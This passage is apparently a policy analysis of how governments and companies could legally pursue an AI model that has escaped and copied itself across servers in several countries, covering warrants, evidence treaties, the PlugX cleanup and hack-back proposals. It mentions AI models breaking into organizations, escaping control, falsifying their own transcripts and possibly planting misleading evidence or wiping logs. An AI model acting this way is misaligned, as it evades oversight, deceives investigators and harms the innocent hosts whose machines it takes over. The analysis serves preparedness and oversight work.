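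The FBI was stretched before that. In January 2024, then-director Christopher Wray told Congress that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all those staff worked only on China. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's records of cyber victims were incomplete and unreliable, and that it hadn't told all victims of their rights. The audit is old, but notifying victims would be a central task in a rogue AI case.

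Past operations are also good evidence of capacity. The FBI planned and carried out the router and botnet operations of the past few years, some of them against Chinese state hackers who fought back. It has cyber squads in field offices across the country and a team it can send to a major incident within hours. In February 2024 the NCA led an international operation that took over the systems of LockBit, then one of the world's most active ransomware groups. The agents who did this work know how to take control of a hostile network without alerting its operators.

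They had time to prepare, though, as the FBI did before the Volt Typhoon operation. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) found that judges in Utah spent a median of about three minutes reviewing an electronic warrant application. Most of the delay in getting a warrant comes earlier, when officers establish what happened and write it down. If that took three hours, the model could have moved three more times, and the warrant would cover none of the new machines unless the judge could authorize a search across districts.

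The Justice Department aimed to open a case or take some investigative step within 72 hours in 65% of reported ransomware incidents. That goal is sensible for ransomware, whose victims may spend weeks rebuilding their systems, but it is far too slow for a model that can copy itself within hours.

Examining the evidence would be another bottleneck. The agents in the July attack took one recorded action about every 22 seconds on average. METR and Redwood spent six days examining OpenAI's records, even with a model's help. The FBI hasn't publicly described doing anything similar. It could hire outside experts or borrow them from CAISI, but many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies, and one of those companies might be the suspect.

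Europe has a comparable shortage. Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They are responsible for every large developer that sells in the EU. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. That may be enough for a few investigations of known companies, but the office has neither the staff nor the legal power to pursue copies of a model from one host to the next.

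### Rehearsing the response

Governments have started to practice responding to AI incidents. In June 2024, CISA ran a simulated attack on an AI system with technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Participants told Axios that responding to such an attack would take a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members in an AI crisis.

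*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise closest to the hypothetical. RAND, an American research organization, ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time playing the president's most senior security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

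At the start, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president. A week later in the story, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls and whose motives are unknown. They are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

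The participants' decisions depended mostly on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in closing off networks before the agents spread further. Smith and colleagues note that the government could hardly do both. In the meantime, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers the attackers might have entered.

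They also wanted to capture a copy of the AI and study it quickly, find out who had built it, and establish whether the attack was an accident. Many doubted that the government could do this without the AI companies, where most of the talent is. They recognized that the government would have a limited view of the agents' behavior and would need information from the affected networks' owners and operators. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

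These views come from a small group reacting to an extreme scenario, so they are weak evidence about the chances of catching three copies on three known machines. They also don't measure how well the FBI or CISA would perform. The current officials came from the defense, foreign affairs, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence community, which includes part of the FBI, but Smith and colleagues don't list the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, among those invited. The exercise also left out the trace, because the organizers told the participants between the two rounds that AI agents were responsible.

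## What changes when the trail crosses a border?

A US judge can authorize the FBI to search the server in Ohio but can't give it any authority in Germany. Police powers stop at the border unless the other country agrees, so the host and the German police are best placed to deal with the copy there. Most treaties on foreign evidence are for prosecutors investigating a crime. The California company can't use them, and prosecutors may not be able to either if the model escaped without human help.

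### What a warrant or the host's consent is worth in Germany

The United States may make it a crime to hack an Ohio university from Germany, but it may not send officers into Germany to enforce that law. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Even when Rule 41 lets a US judge approve a remote search of a computer whose location is hidden, the warrant gives the FBI no rights under German law if the computer turns out to be in Germany.

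Courts may accept evidence that their own country's police obtained abroad, even if the other country considers it stolen. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded a password that one of them typed, and used it to copy files from computers in Russia. A US court let prosecutors use the files in *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001). Russia's security service responded by opening a criminal case against one of the agents.

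Under Section 202a of the German Criminal Code, a private investigator who gains unauthorized access to specially protected data not meant for them faces up to three years in prison, even if they are working from outside Germany. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that most countries treat unauthorized access to their computers as a domestic offense wherever it originates, and that a US government contract gives no immunity.

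The German host's consent helps the company more than the FBI. If the host invites the company's engineers to examine its systems, their access is authorized, though data protection law still limits what data they can send home. If an FBI agent logs in on the same invitation, the US government is investigating on German territory. A hosting firm can't waive Germany's rights as a state. Germany might also object to the engineers if they were following the FBI's instructions.

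### Which routes are open?

| Route | In force in December 2026? | Who may use it | Speed | Use against the German copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual legal assistance** | Yes | Prosecutors, through their governments | Often months | German authorities search the machine and send the evidence |
| **Budapest Convention, preservation request** | Yes | Authorities of member countries | Possibly hours | The host keeps its existing data |
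| **Budapest Convention, Article 32** | Yes | Authorities of member countries | Immediate | Public data, or data that someone entitled to disclose it agrees to share |
| **CLOUD Act order** | Yes | US prosecutors | Often days | None, unless the host is subject to US jurisdiction |
| **EU e-Evidence Regulation** | Yes, since August 18 | Judicial authorities in EU countries except Denmark | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | Authorities elsewhere in the EU can order the host to produce data |
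| **Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention** | No | Authorities of member countries, once in force | Faster than ordinary assistance | None yet |
| **UN Cybercrime Convention** | No | Authorities of member countries, once in force | Depends on the request | None yet |

Mutual legal assistance gives investigators access to the most evidence. Under this process, the US government asks Germany for help, and German officers search the machine under German law. But DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) notes that such requests can take months. According to Lawfare, the US Justice Department and Europol, the EU's police agency, accept that the transatlantic system can't promptly handle the number of requests for electronic evidence.

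The FBI should therefore start with a preservation request under the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime. It has 82 parties, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), and they include the United States and Germany. Each party must have a contact point available around the clock. The FBI could use this channel to ask Germany to make the host keep its logs for at least 60 days while the formal request goes ahead. That would preserve the evidence but wouldn't stop the copy from running.

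Under Article 32 of the convention, police don't need another government's permission to read publicly available data, wherever it is stored, which covers the commands in the code repository. They also don't need permission to access or receive data in another member country if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. The committee that oversees the convention has advised that service providers probably can't give valid consent for their users' data. The German host might therefore share its own network logs, but probably not a customer's disk. Article 32 doesn't cover deletion, so the FBI couldn't rely on it to remove the model.

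Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the provider's location matters more than the server's. Lawfare explains that US prosecutors can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose contents it controls, even if it stores them abroad. If the copy were in an American cloud company's data center in Frankfurt, prosecutors could obtain the files by serving an ordinary US warrant on the company. They could not use such a warrant to compel a German host with no US business.

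German prosecutors would have the opposite problem with the Virginia account. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars the provider from giving them the account's contents directly. The CLOUD Act lets the US government sign agreements that remove this restriction, but CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* lists only two, with Britain and Australia. DFRLab reports that talks with the EU were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 and are now frozen. A participant in its workshops called the British agreement highly valuable, but limits on investigating the other country's nationals have been harder to work around than they looked on paper.

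### Orders within Europe, and two treaties that aren't in force

The e-Evidence Regulation is more useful if the model moves from Germany to Finland. A German prosecutor or judge could then send an order straight to the Finnish host instead of going through the Finnish government. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, the host would have ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The model could make nine more hops in those eight hours. The emergency deadline generally applies only when there is an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, including through an attack on critical infrastructure. The host might also have to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

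Companies must comply wherever they store the data and risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover if they don't, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). A German prosecutor could thus send an order to the Virginia cloud provider if it offers its services in the EU. The provider might then have to break either European or American law. Under the regulation, courts must weigh such conflicts case by case, but most participants in DFRLab's workshops doubted this would help much.

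The system is also new and incomplete. In March 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that hadn't reported putting the accompanying directive fully into national law. By August 20, Germany was one of three countries implementing the EU requirements, according to Noerr's *The E-Evidence Act* (2026).

The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention would help with the hypothetical because both the United States and Germany have signed it. It would let police ask foreign providers directly for a customer's identity, and it would speed up help in emergencies and support joint investigation teams. But it needs five ratifications to take effect, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories and only four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April 2026.

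The UN Cybercrime Convention is much further from taking effect. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that it has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, and that the United States hasn't signed it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Germany signed in June 2026.

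Governments are already discussing additions to the UN convention. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe a Chinese proposal to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI and a Russian one on the criminal use of AI. Both proposals target people who use AI, so neither would resolve the case of a model that nobody was directing. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's technology-neutral wording can already cover conduct involving AI if that conduct meets the definition of an offense.

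Nearly all these routes depend on a criminal investigation. German prosecutors need factual signs of a crime to open a case, and German law generally punishes computer offenses only if someone commits them intentionally. The FBI's request would therefore face the same difficulty as a US warrant if no person was behind the escape.

Besides investigating crimes, Germany's state police forces must avert dangers to public safety, and they don't need a suspect to do so. They might order the host to disconnect the machine, or seize it, because the copy threatens other people's computers. No German court appears to have considered an escaped AI, but this power fits such a case better than the evidence treaties do. The California company can't use any of the official routes itself, but it can call the German police and send them the machine's address, the hashes of the weights and the commands in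 the repository.

### How ten countries cleaned up PlugX

The removal of the PlugX malware is the best working model for dealing with infected computers across many countries. Hackers backed by the Chinese government used PlugX to control computers and steal information, and one version spread through USB drives. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an address that infected computers still contacted for commands. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reports that Sekoia counted more than 2.495 million infections in over 170 countries.

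Sekoia found two ways to tell the malware to delete itself, one that cleaned only the computer and one that also cleaned attached USB drives. But its researchers worried about the legal consequences of sending commands to so many strangers' machines, according to The Record. Sekoia instead proposed a "sovereign disinfection process", in which each country's authorities would decide whether to clean computers on their own networks.

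French police had taken control of the PlugX malware's command infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The Paris prosecutor's office, whose prosecutors belong to the French judiciary, supervised the operation together with a gendarmerie cyber unit. Its first wave cleaned the systems of about a hundred victims in France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta, according to SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections*.

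Sekoia built a website for the other countries in a week. Their officials could log in, see which of their networks had infections and choose the addresses to clean. When an infected computer at one of those addresses contacted the server, the server replied with a small program that removed the malware, and recorded what it had done. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for connection logs, 22 showed interest in active cleanup and ten carried it out. The server sent 59,475 of these programs to 5,539 internet addresses.

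According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI got the first of nine warrants to delete PlugX from computers in the United States from a federal court in Pennsylvania in August 2024. It had already tested the commands to confirm that they didn't disrupt legitimate functions or collect the contents of people's files. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI told owners afterwards, through their internet providers. It hadn't warned them beforehand because the hackers might have changed the malware, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

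The arrangement let one company handle the technical work while each government took responsibility for computers in its own territory. A similar arrangement could work for the escaped model. The platform that hosts the code repository could sort by country the addresses that fetch the commands and give each police force the list for its country, subject to disclosure laws.

But PlugX was an unusually easy target. It had a delete function, and its operators had lost control of the address that the infected computers were contacting. Even so, about ten months passed between Sekoia's takeover and the first cleanup. The French and American totals together are fewer than 10,000 addresses and computers, less than half a percent of the infections Sekoia had counted, although Sekoia probably counted some machines more than once. An incomplete cleanup would be worse with a model that can copy itself,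 because computers in countries that don't take part could infect the cleaned ones again.

### Countries that let officials break in

Australia, Japan and the Netherlands have laws that let officials enter computers and interfere with what is on them. The laws differ on whether officials need a suspect and on what happens if the computer is abroad.

| | Australia | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
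| **Trigger** | Reasonable suspicion of a serious offense that disrupting data would help to frustrate | Signs of a cyberattack that could cause serious harm, and an urgent need to act | Suspicion of a serious crime and an urgent need to investigate; the suspect must be using the computer |
| **Approval** | A judge or a nominated tribunal member; in an emergency, a senior officer first | An independent oversight commission, beforehand unless there is no time | A prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorization |
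| **Permitted acts** | Enter premises; copy, add, alter or delete data; hide the operation | Enter attacking servers and delete or disable harmful programs | Enter remotely, copy data and monitor use; in the most serious cases, make data inaccessible |
| **Reach abroad** | With the foreign country's consent, unless officers can't determine where the data is | Foreign servers, after consulting the foreign minister | Through legal assistance if police know the location; they may act alone if they can't reasonably determine it |

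Australia introduced data disruption warrants in 2021 and has rarely used them. The federal police received all five warrants issued between September 2021 and December 2024, according to figures from the Parliament of Australia. The national security law monitor found the power effective but the system for issuing the warrants unfit for powers this invasive, according to the Law Council of Australia (2025). The power was due to expire on September 4, 2026. A bill introduced in March would extend it to 2029, but police may have lost the power if Parliament didn't pass it in time.

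Japan's rules are the newest. Parliament passed the active cyber defense law in May 2025, and operations began on October 1, 2026. The police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, can now enter a server before an attack does any damage. A senior official described this as the online equivalent of the ability to strike enemy bases, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). But the government's new powers to collect communications data don't take effect until November 23, 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, Japan may have more power to disable an attacking server than to find it.

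The Dutch police got their hacking power in March 2019, under a law called Computer Crime III. This power is the worst fit for an AI acting alone, because the police may enter only a computer that a suspect is using. The suspect can be unidentified, but there would be no suspect once the police knew that no person was involved.

An Australian officer would face much the same problem, since the warrant depends on a suspected offense. Officers can use a quicker procedure if there is an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial property damage, but it also appears to require an investigation into an offense.

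Japan's police could act against an autonomous model most easily. The provision they would use covers data traffic and programs that threaten serious harm, so they don't have to identify an offender. But it refers to wrongful acts, which a court might read as acts by a person. The military provision is stricter because it requires an especially organized and planned attack by somebody outside Japan.

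### Would entering the German server violate sovereignty?

Suppose the copy in Germany starts attacking a hospital in Osaka, and Japanese police delete it without asking Germany. Japanese law might allow this, but international law might not, and governments disagree about where the limit is.

Britain takes the most permissive view. Its attorney general said in 2018 that there was no specific rule of sovereignty against cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. In 2016, the US State Department's legal adviser said only that remote operations on computers in another country don't automatically violate international law. France stated in 2019 that unauthorized entry into French systems may violate its sovereignty. Germany also treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but wrote in 2021 that minor effects below a certain threshold don't break it.

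On Germany's view, Japan could argue that deleting one unwanted program had too little effect to violate German sovereignty. The deletion would be much harder to defend if it crashed a machine that also served a German hospital. Police operations also raise the older objection from the *Lotus* case, because collecting evidence on another state's territory is an exercise of state power even if it causes no damage. The Dutch government acknowledged in 2019 that opinions differ on when police may investigate across borders online without a treaty.

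States have sometimes used servers on their own territory to act on computers abroad. In 2019, French gendarmes took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to remove the malware from more than 850,000 computers, mostly in Latin America. Public accounts don't mention country-by-country approvals like those France later used for PlugX. The case is some evidence that governments tolerate helpful cleanups, but the affected countries' silence doesn't prove that they consider them lawful.

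### Necessity and a host state that does nothing

A state that breaks an international rule can sometimes plead necessity. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), its action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Self-defense requires an armed attack, but necessity doesn't require any wrongdoing, so it fits an accidental escape better. The Commission's commentary discusses the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, Britain bombed the wreck outside its territorial waters to burn the leaking oil, and no state protested.

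The Osaka hospital might be in grave danger, but Japan would also have to show that it had no other way to stop the attack. If the German police could disconnect the machine in an hour and the hospital could safely wait that long, the plea would fail. It would be stronger if nobody answered, or if the copy kept moving between countries faster than Japan could contact them. The plea would also fail if the model had only copied itself onto a server without threatening anything essential.

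A state also can't plead necessity if it helped cause the danger. A private company's mistake doesn't automatically count as its government's, but the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the Mythos 5 test, is part of the British government. If a model escaped from such a test and Britain entered a German server to delete it, Germany could argue that Britain had caused the emergency.

If Germany knew about the copy and did nothing, Japan would have a second argument. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Some governments, including Germany's, apply this duty to computers. If Germany breached it, Japan could take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make Germany meet its obligations. Japan would normally have to call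 on Germany to act before taking them, and they would have to be proportionate.

Britain and the United States haven't accepted that the duty binds states in cyberspace, so they would have trouble relying on it. It is also unclear whether an AI that no state controls can violate another state's rights. A government breaches the duty only if it knows about the attack and fails to take reasonable steps, so having police who are slower than the model isn't enough. The California company can't invoke necessity or countermeasures, because under these rules only states can. If its engineers broke into the German server, they would have to defend themselves in a German court under German law.

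## Should companies be allowed to hack back?

Hacking back means responding to an attack by entering or disrupting someone else's computer without their permission. For the California company, it would be the quickest way to learn what the copies are doing, but it would probably be a crime in both the United States and Germany. Some lawyers and members of Congress have long wanted to legalize it, because companies can often act before the police and know more about the attack. In August 2026, President Trump met part of this demand by ordering a program under which vetted companies may break into foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf. The program probably couldn't be used against an American company's escaped model unless a foreign group had stolen the model or taken it over.

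### Does the law already allow it?

*The Hackback Debate*, a collection of blog posts by Baker, Kerr and Volokh that the law firm Steptoe compiled in 2012, contains many of the arguments. Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security, thought the CFAA already allowed some hacking back. Students had found that the tools attackers use to control hacked computers were full of security holes. A victim could exploit those holes to get into the machine relaying the attacker's commands, and with luck into the attacker's own computer.

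The CFAA never defines "authorization". Baker argued that the term could include a victim's right to follow its stolen data, and that courts should resolve the doubt in the defendant's favor, as they usually do with criminal statutes. In a related post, *The Legality of Counterhacking*, Baker added that more than one person can have rights to the data on a computer. An AI company pursuing its own weights could make the same arguments.

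Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer crimes prosecutor, replied that people may not break into a stranger's house to get their belongings back. Even a rescuer who enters without permission has to rely on a defense such as necessity. On this view, hacking back violates the CFAA, and a company could escape conviction only if a court accepted such a defense. The Supreme Court's later reasoning in *Van Buren* supports Kerr's position, because a right to information doesn't by itself entitle anyone to get it from a particular computer.

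Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, thought a defense might well exist. Courts allow self-defense in federal assault cases even though the statute doesn't mention it, and he thought they might likewise let a defendant argue that breaking into a computer was necessary to defend property. Kerr doubted this because Congress wrote an exception for law enforcement into the CFAA but none for self-defense, and because he found only about 30 federal criminal cases that discussed defense of property, nearly all about physical assaults. He acknowledged that he and Volokh were both guessing, since no court had ruled on the question.

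Volokh's argument would barely help the California company. The defense he described covers harm to an aggressor who is threatening someone's property, but the university isn't an aggressor and its server isn't attacking the company. A hospital under attack from that server would have a better claim, though Volokh was unsure what a victim should be allowed to do to a hijacked computer.

Baker and Kerr disagreed less about policy than about the law. Kerr thought a general right of digital self-defense would be a terrible idea, but according to Baker, he accepted that Congress might permit hacking back in some circumstances. After a later debate, Baker wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hackback Debates* that he and Kerr had a surprising amount in common.

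### The arguments for and against permission

Supporters' best argument is that companies could supply more investigators and act faster than the government. Baker doubted that the government had enough skilled people to wait inside hundreds of company networks for an attacker to log in, and he suspected that most companies wouldn't want them there. Companies could instead hire their own investigators, under rules like those for private detectives. He didn't want these investigators to wreck the attacker's machines. A computer that relays an attacker's commands may hold records of hundreds of other victims who don't know they were attacked, so an investigator gains more by reading those records than by disabling the computer.

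This argument is stronger when a rogue AI is involved. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't noticed that Claude models had broken in. The Ohio server might reveal the next victim within minutes, while the copy is still there.

Opponents' best argument is that other people bear the risks a company chooses to take. A general permission would cover careless and dishonest companies as well as competent ones, and a host that found an intruder on its server couldn't easily tell them apart. Calling the host, going to court or waiting for the police takes longer, but it lets someone outside the company examine the evidence first. That check is especially valuable if the company might be liable for the break-in.

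The first specific objection is misattribution. Kerr pointed out that a victim can see only the last computer the attack traffic passed through. An attacker could therefore route attacks through a business he disliked and wait for the victims to strike back at it, which Kerr called a bankshot. Baker answered that investigators find the real source by getting into the intermediate machine. That is a fair reply if the investigator only looks, but it doesn't justify disabling anything before the source is clear.

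An AI's owner can identify its model better than most victims can identify a hacker, because the owner can compare files with the original weights. But the owner has to get into the machine holding those files first. A capable model could also try to provoke an attack on a particular server by planting signs of a copy there. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so investigators can't assume that the evidence a model leaves is genuine.

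Baker was less convincing about innocent hosts. He argued that the owner of a hijacked computer has already lost control and privacy, so a defender who enters it does little additional harm. But the university still has an interest in keeping another stranger out of its students' records, and the defender could crash the server or alter evidence the university needs. Volokh, who was more sympathetic to hacking back than Kerr, worried about a defender disabling a hijacked computer belonging to a hospital, an airport or an emergency call center. Baker treated innocent intermediaries as the harder case, and every machine in the hypothetical belongs to an innocent intermediary.

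Hacking back may also escalate a conflict. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that badly managed operations against foreign criminals could intensify the attacks those criminals carry out with hostile states. Supporters reply that companies can target ordinary gangs and leave foreign governments to the military. Two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, broadly support using private companies, but their paper *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* concedes that gangs and governments are hard to separate. Some Russian criminals work for the state, and some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. A model that nobody controls has no government behind it, but entering a German server to catch it could still cause a dispute with Germany.

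Criminals might also retaliate against the people who hack them. CSIS says companies have raised serious concerns about this, particularly about drug cartels. It suggests starting with low-risk work, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and wants the Justice Department and the FBI to prepare plans to protect employees. An escaped model is less likely to threaten anyone's family, but it might notice an investigator on the Ohio server and respond by wiping its logs, moving elsewhere or attacking the investigator's network.

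### From the gray zone to letters of marque

In 2016, a task force at George Washington University tried to find a middle position. Its report, *Into the Gray Zone*, used "active defense" for the range of measures between ordinary security and outright hacking back. Decoys on a company's own network were among the least risky. Tracking beacons, botnet takedowns and missions to recover stolen data were riskier, and the report said companies should carry out the riskiest ones only in close cooperation with the government. It opposed a general right to hack back but called for clearer legal permission for some measures short of that. Nuala O'Connor, one of the task force's four co-chairs, objected that the report gave too little weight to the danger to innocent internet users.

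The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have gone further, giving victims of persistent intrusions a defense to prosecution under the CFAA if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or monitor the attacker's behavior. They would first have had to notify the FBI and receive an acknowledgment, but they would not have needed its approval. The people whose computers they entered could still have sued them. Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the bill in 2017 and 2019, and it died both times without a vote.

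The bill dealt with the innocent-host problem by excluding remote access to an "intermediary" computer, one that an attacker had used but didn't own or mainly control. The Ohio server would probably have fallen under that exclusion. The California company might not have qualified as a victim, because perhaps nobody had broken into its systems. The bill was written for thefts by outsiders, but when a model leaves by itself, the intrusion comes from the company's own systems.

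Recent bills draw on letters of marque, government licenses that let private ships attack a country's enemies and keep some of what they captured. The Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them, but the federal government hasn't issued any since the War of 1812, apart from one disputed wartime example involving a blimp. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), from Rep. David Schweikert's office, describes a plan to license private hackers to recover stolen assets and prevent further attacks. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (2025), the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren liked the general idea but expected the bill to fail as written.

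In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mike Lee introduced a broader version, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, which would let the president license private hackers to spy on, disrupt and take assets from foreign individuals, groups or entities on a public list. License holders would post a bond and keep a log of their activities for at least five years. The president could require them to give the government up to 15% of what they recovered, to pay for bounties. The bill would bar lawsuits against them over acts that the license expressly authorized, but an American statute wouldn't protect them in a German court.

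The reward makes some sense for stolen cryptocurrency, but catching an escaped model would produce no money to share. The bill also covers only assets outside the United States and bans operations that knowingly target American citizens or entities. Those limits rule out the university and probably the Virginia provider. Hardy (2026) wrote in September, in *Missed the Marque*, that the bill was making no progress.

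### What the August memorandum allows

The administration's plans changed during 2026. Its March 6 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. CyberScoop reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then said he wasn't talking about companies running offensive campaigns, but wanted them to help the government by sharing what they knew about threats. In April, Defense One (2026) found that many federal contractors supported the effort but were unsure where defense ended and offense began.

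On August 12, Trump signed a memorandum that does allow companies to take part in offensive operations. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders the National Coordination Center, part of the Homeland Security Task Force, to set up a program for two kinds of operation:

- A cyber surveillance operation enters a system without its owner's or operator's authorization, mainly to collect information, and tries to remain undetected.
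- A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems, or the information on them.

A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Each department appoints one of the program's two directors. The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

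A company that discovers it has exceeded the limits of its approved operation must stop, limit the information it keeps and immediately notify the center, which notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples of exceeding those limits are unintentionally targeting a US person, a system in the United States or a system that a US person controls. The memorandum doesn't rule out operations directed at US persons, but the government must first get any authorization the law requires, such as a warrant.

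The same rule would stop a company that strayed onto a German university's server without approval. For approved operations abroad, the memorandum requires the program to respect America's international obligations and coordinate with the State Department.

The bills and the memorandum differ mostly in how much control they give the government.

| | Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills | Lee's letters-of-marque bill | August memorandum |
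|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could act** | Victims of persistent intrusions | People and companies licensed by the president | Vetted US companies under contract |
| **Main target** | The attacker's computer | Publicly listed foreign threats | Foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime |
| **Government control** | The FBI acknowledges notice | A license with conditions | Written approval of each operation |
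| **Legal protection** | A defense to CFAA prosecution, but not to lawsuits | No lawsuits over expressly authorized acts | No new protection; relies on the CFAA's law enforcement exception |

### Would the contractor be safe from prosecution and lawsuits?

The memorandum requires companies to act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision, in an attempt to bring them within § 1030(f), the CFAA's exception for law enforcement. A president can't extend that exception to companies by memorandum. A company could argue that it is covered because an agency can act through contractors as well as employees, but a judge could decide that Congress meant to exempt only agencies.

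No court has squarely decided the question, according to Cooper and Chertoff's *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026). They explain that law enforcement usually gets court approval for botnet takedowns or works with foreign partners, so judges haven't had to rule on how far the exception goes. It is also unclear whether a company would need approval from a judge, as well as from the directors, for a particular operation.

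The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for following the department's own written instructions. A bigger risk is that the owner of a damaged computer sues and persuades a judge that the exception doesn't cover contractors. Companies also have to consider state computer crime laws, and the doctrine that protects federal officers from state prosecution may not protect companies. Cooper and Chertoff add that, after a recent Supreme Court ruling involving the contractor Fluor, contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government didn't specifically order or authorize.

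Using AI agents would increase this risk. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that exceeds an operation's limits would be acting outside government supervision, which could make the company liable. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that the company could also lose its bond. Human investigators might not keep up with a fast-moving model, so a company hunting one would be tempted to use agents, but it would then have to make sure they didn't go rogue themselves.

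U.S. government approval wouldn't protect anyone from foreign hacking laws, and the memorandum includes no compensation for companies that face foreign fines or lawsuits. A global cloud company with offices and staff in Germany has far more to lose there than a small American contractor.

### Supporters, critics and slow progress

The government cites fraud to justify the program. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts consumers' reported losses to cyber-enabled crime at more than $20.8 billion in 2025. Hardy quotes Uren calling the memorandum "unexpectedly measured". Uren argues that companies could plausibly fill a gap, because the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority gangs and the NSA and the military's Cyber Command have other priorities.

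Hardy accepts that the gap exists but doubts that this program will attract companies skilled enough to fill it. The memorandum offers no clear payment, and its legal foundation is uncertain. Cooper and Chertoff expect that defense contractors and small firms specializing in offensive work are more likely candidates than the companies that criminals attack. That would reduce the danger of victims taking revenge, but the people doing the hacking would know less about the attack.

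CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for the first year and then reconsider. It also wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets, because working out whether a gang has state backing could take months. The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and the US government may assume that a foreign group is neither unless it has clear intelligence otherwise. CSIS therefore overstates this limit when it writes that the memorandum forbids operations against state-associated groups.

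The directors had until October 11 to establish operating procedures. Four days later, the government was still working to fill the program's leadership positions and hadn't settled how to pay or protect companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). As of early December, there is no public sign that the procedures exist or that any company has joined. The memorandum has a classified annex and doesn't require the government to publish the procedures, so some of this may have happened without being made public.

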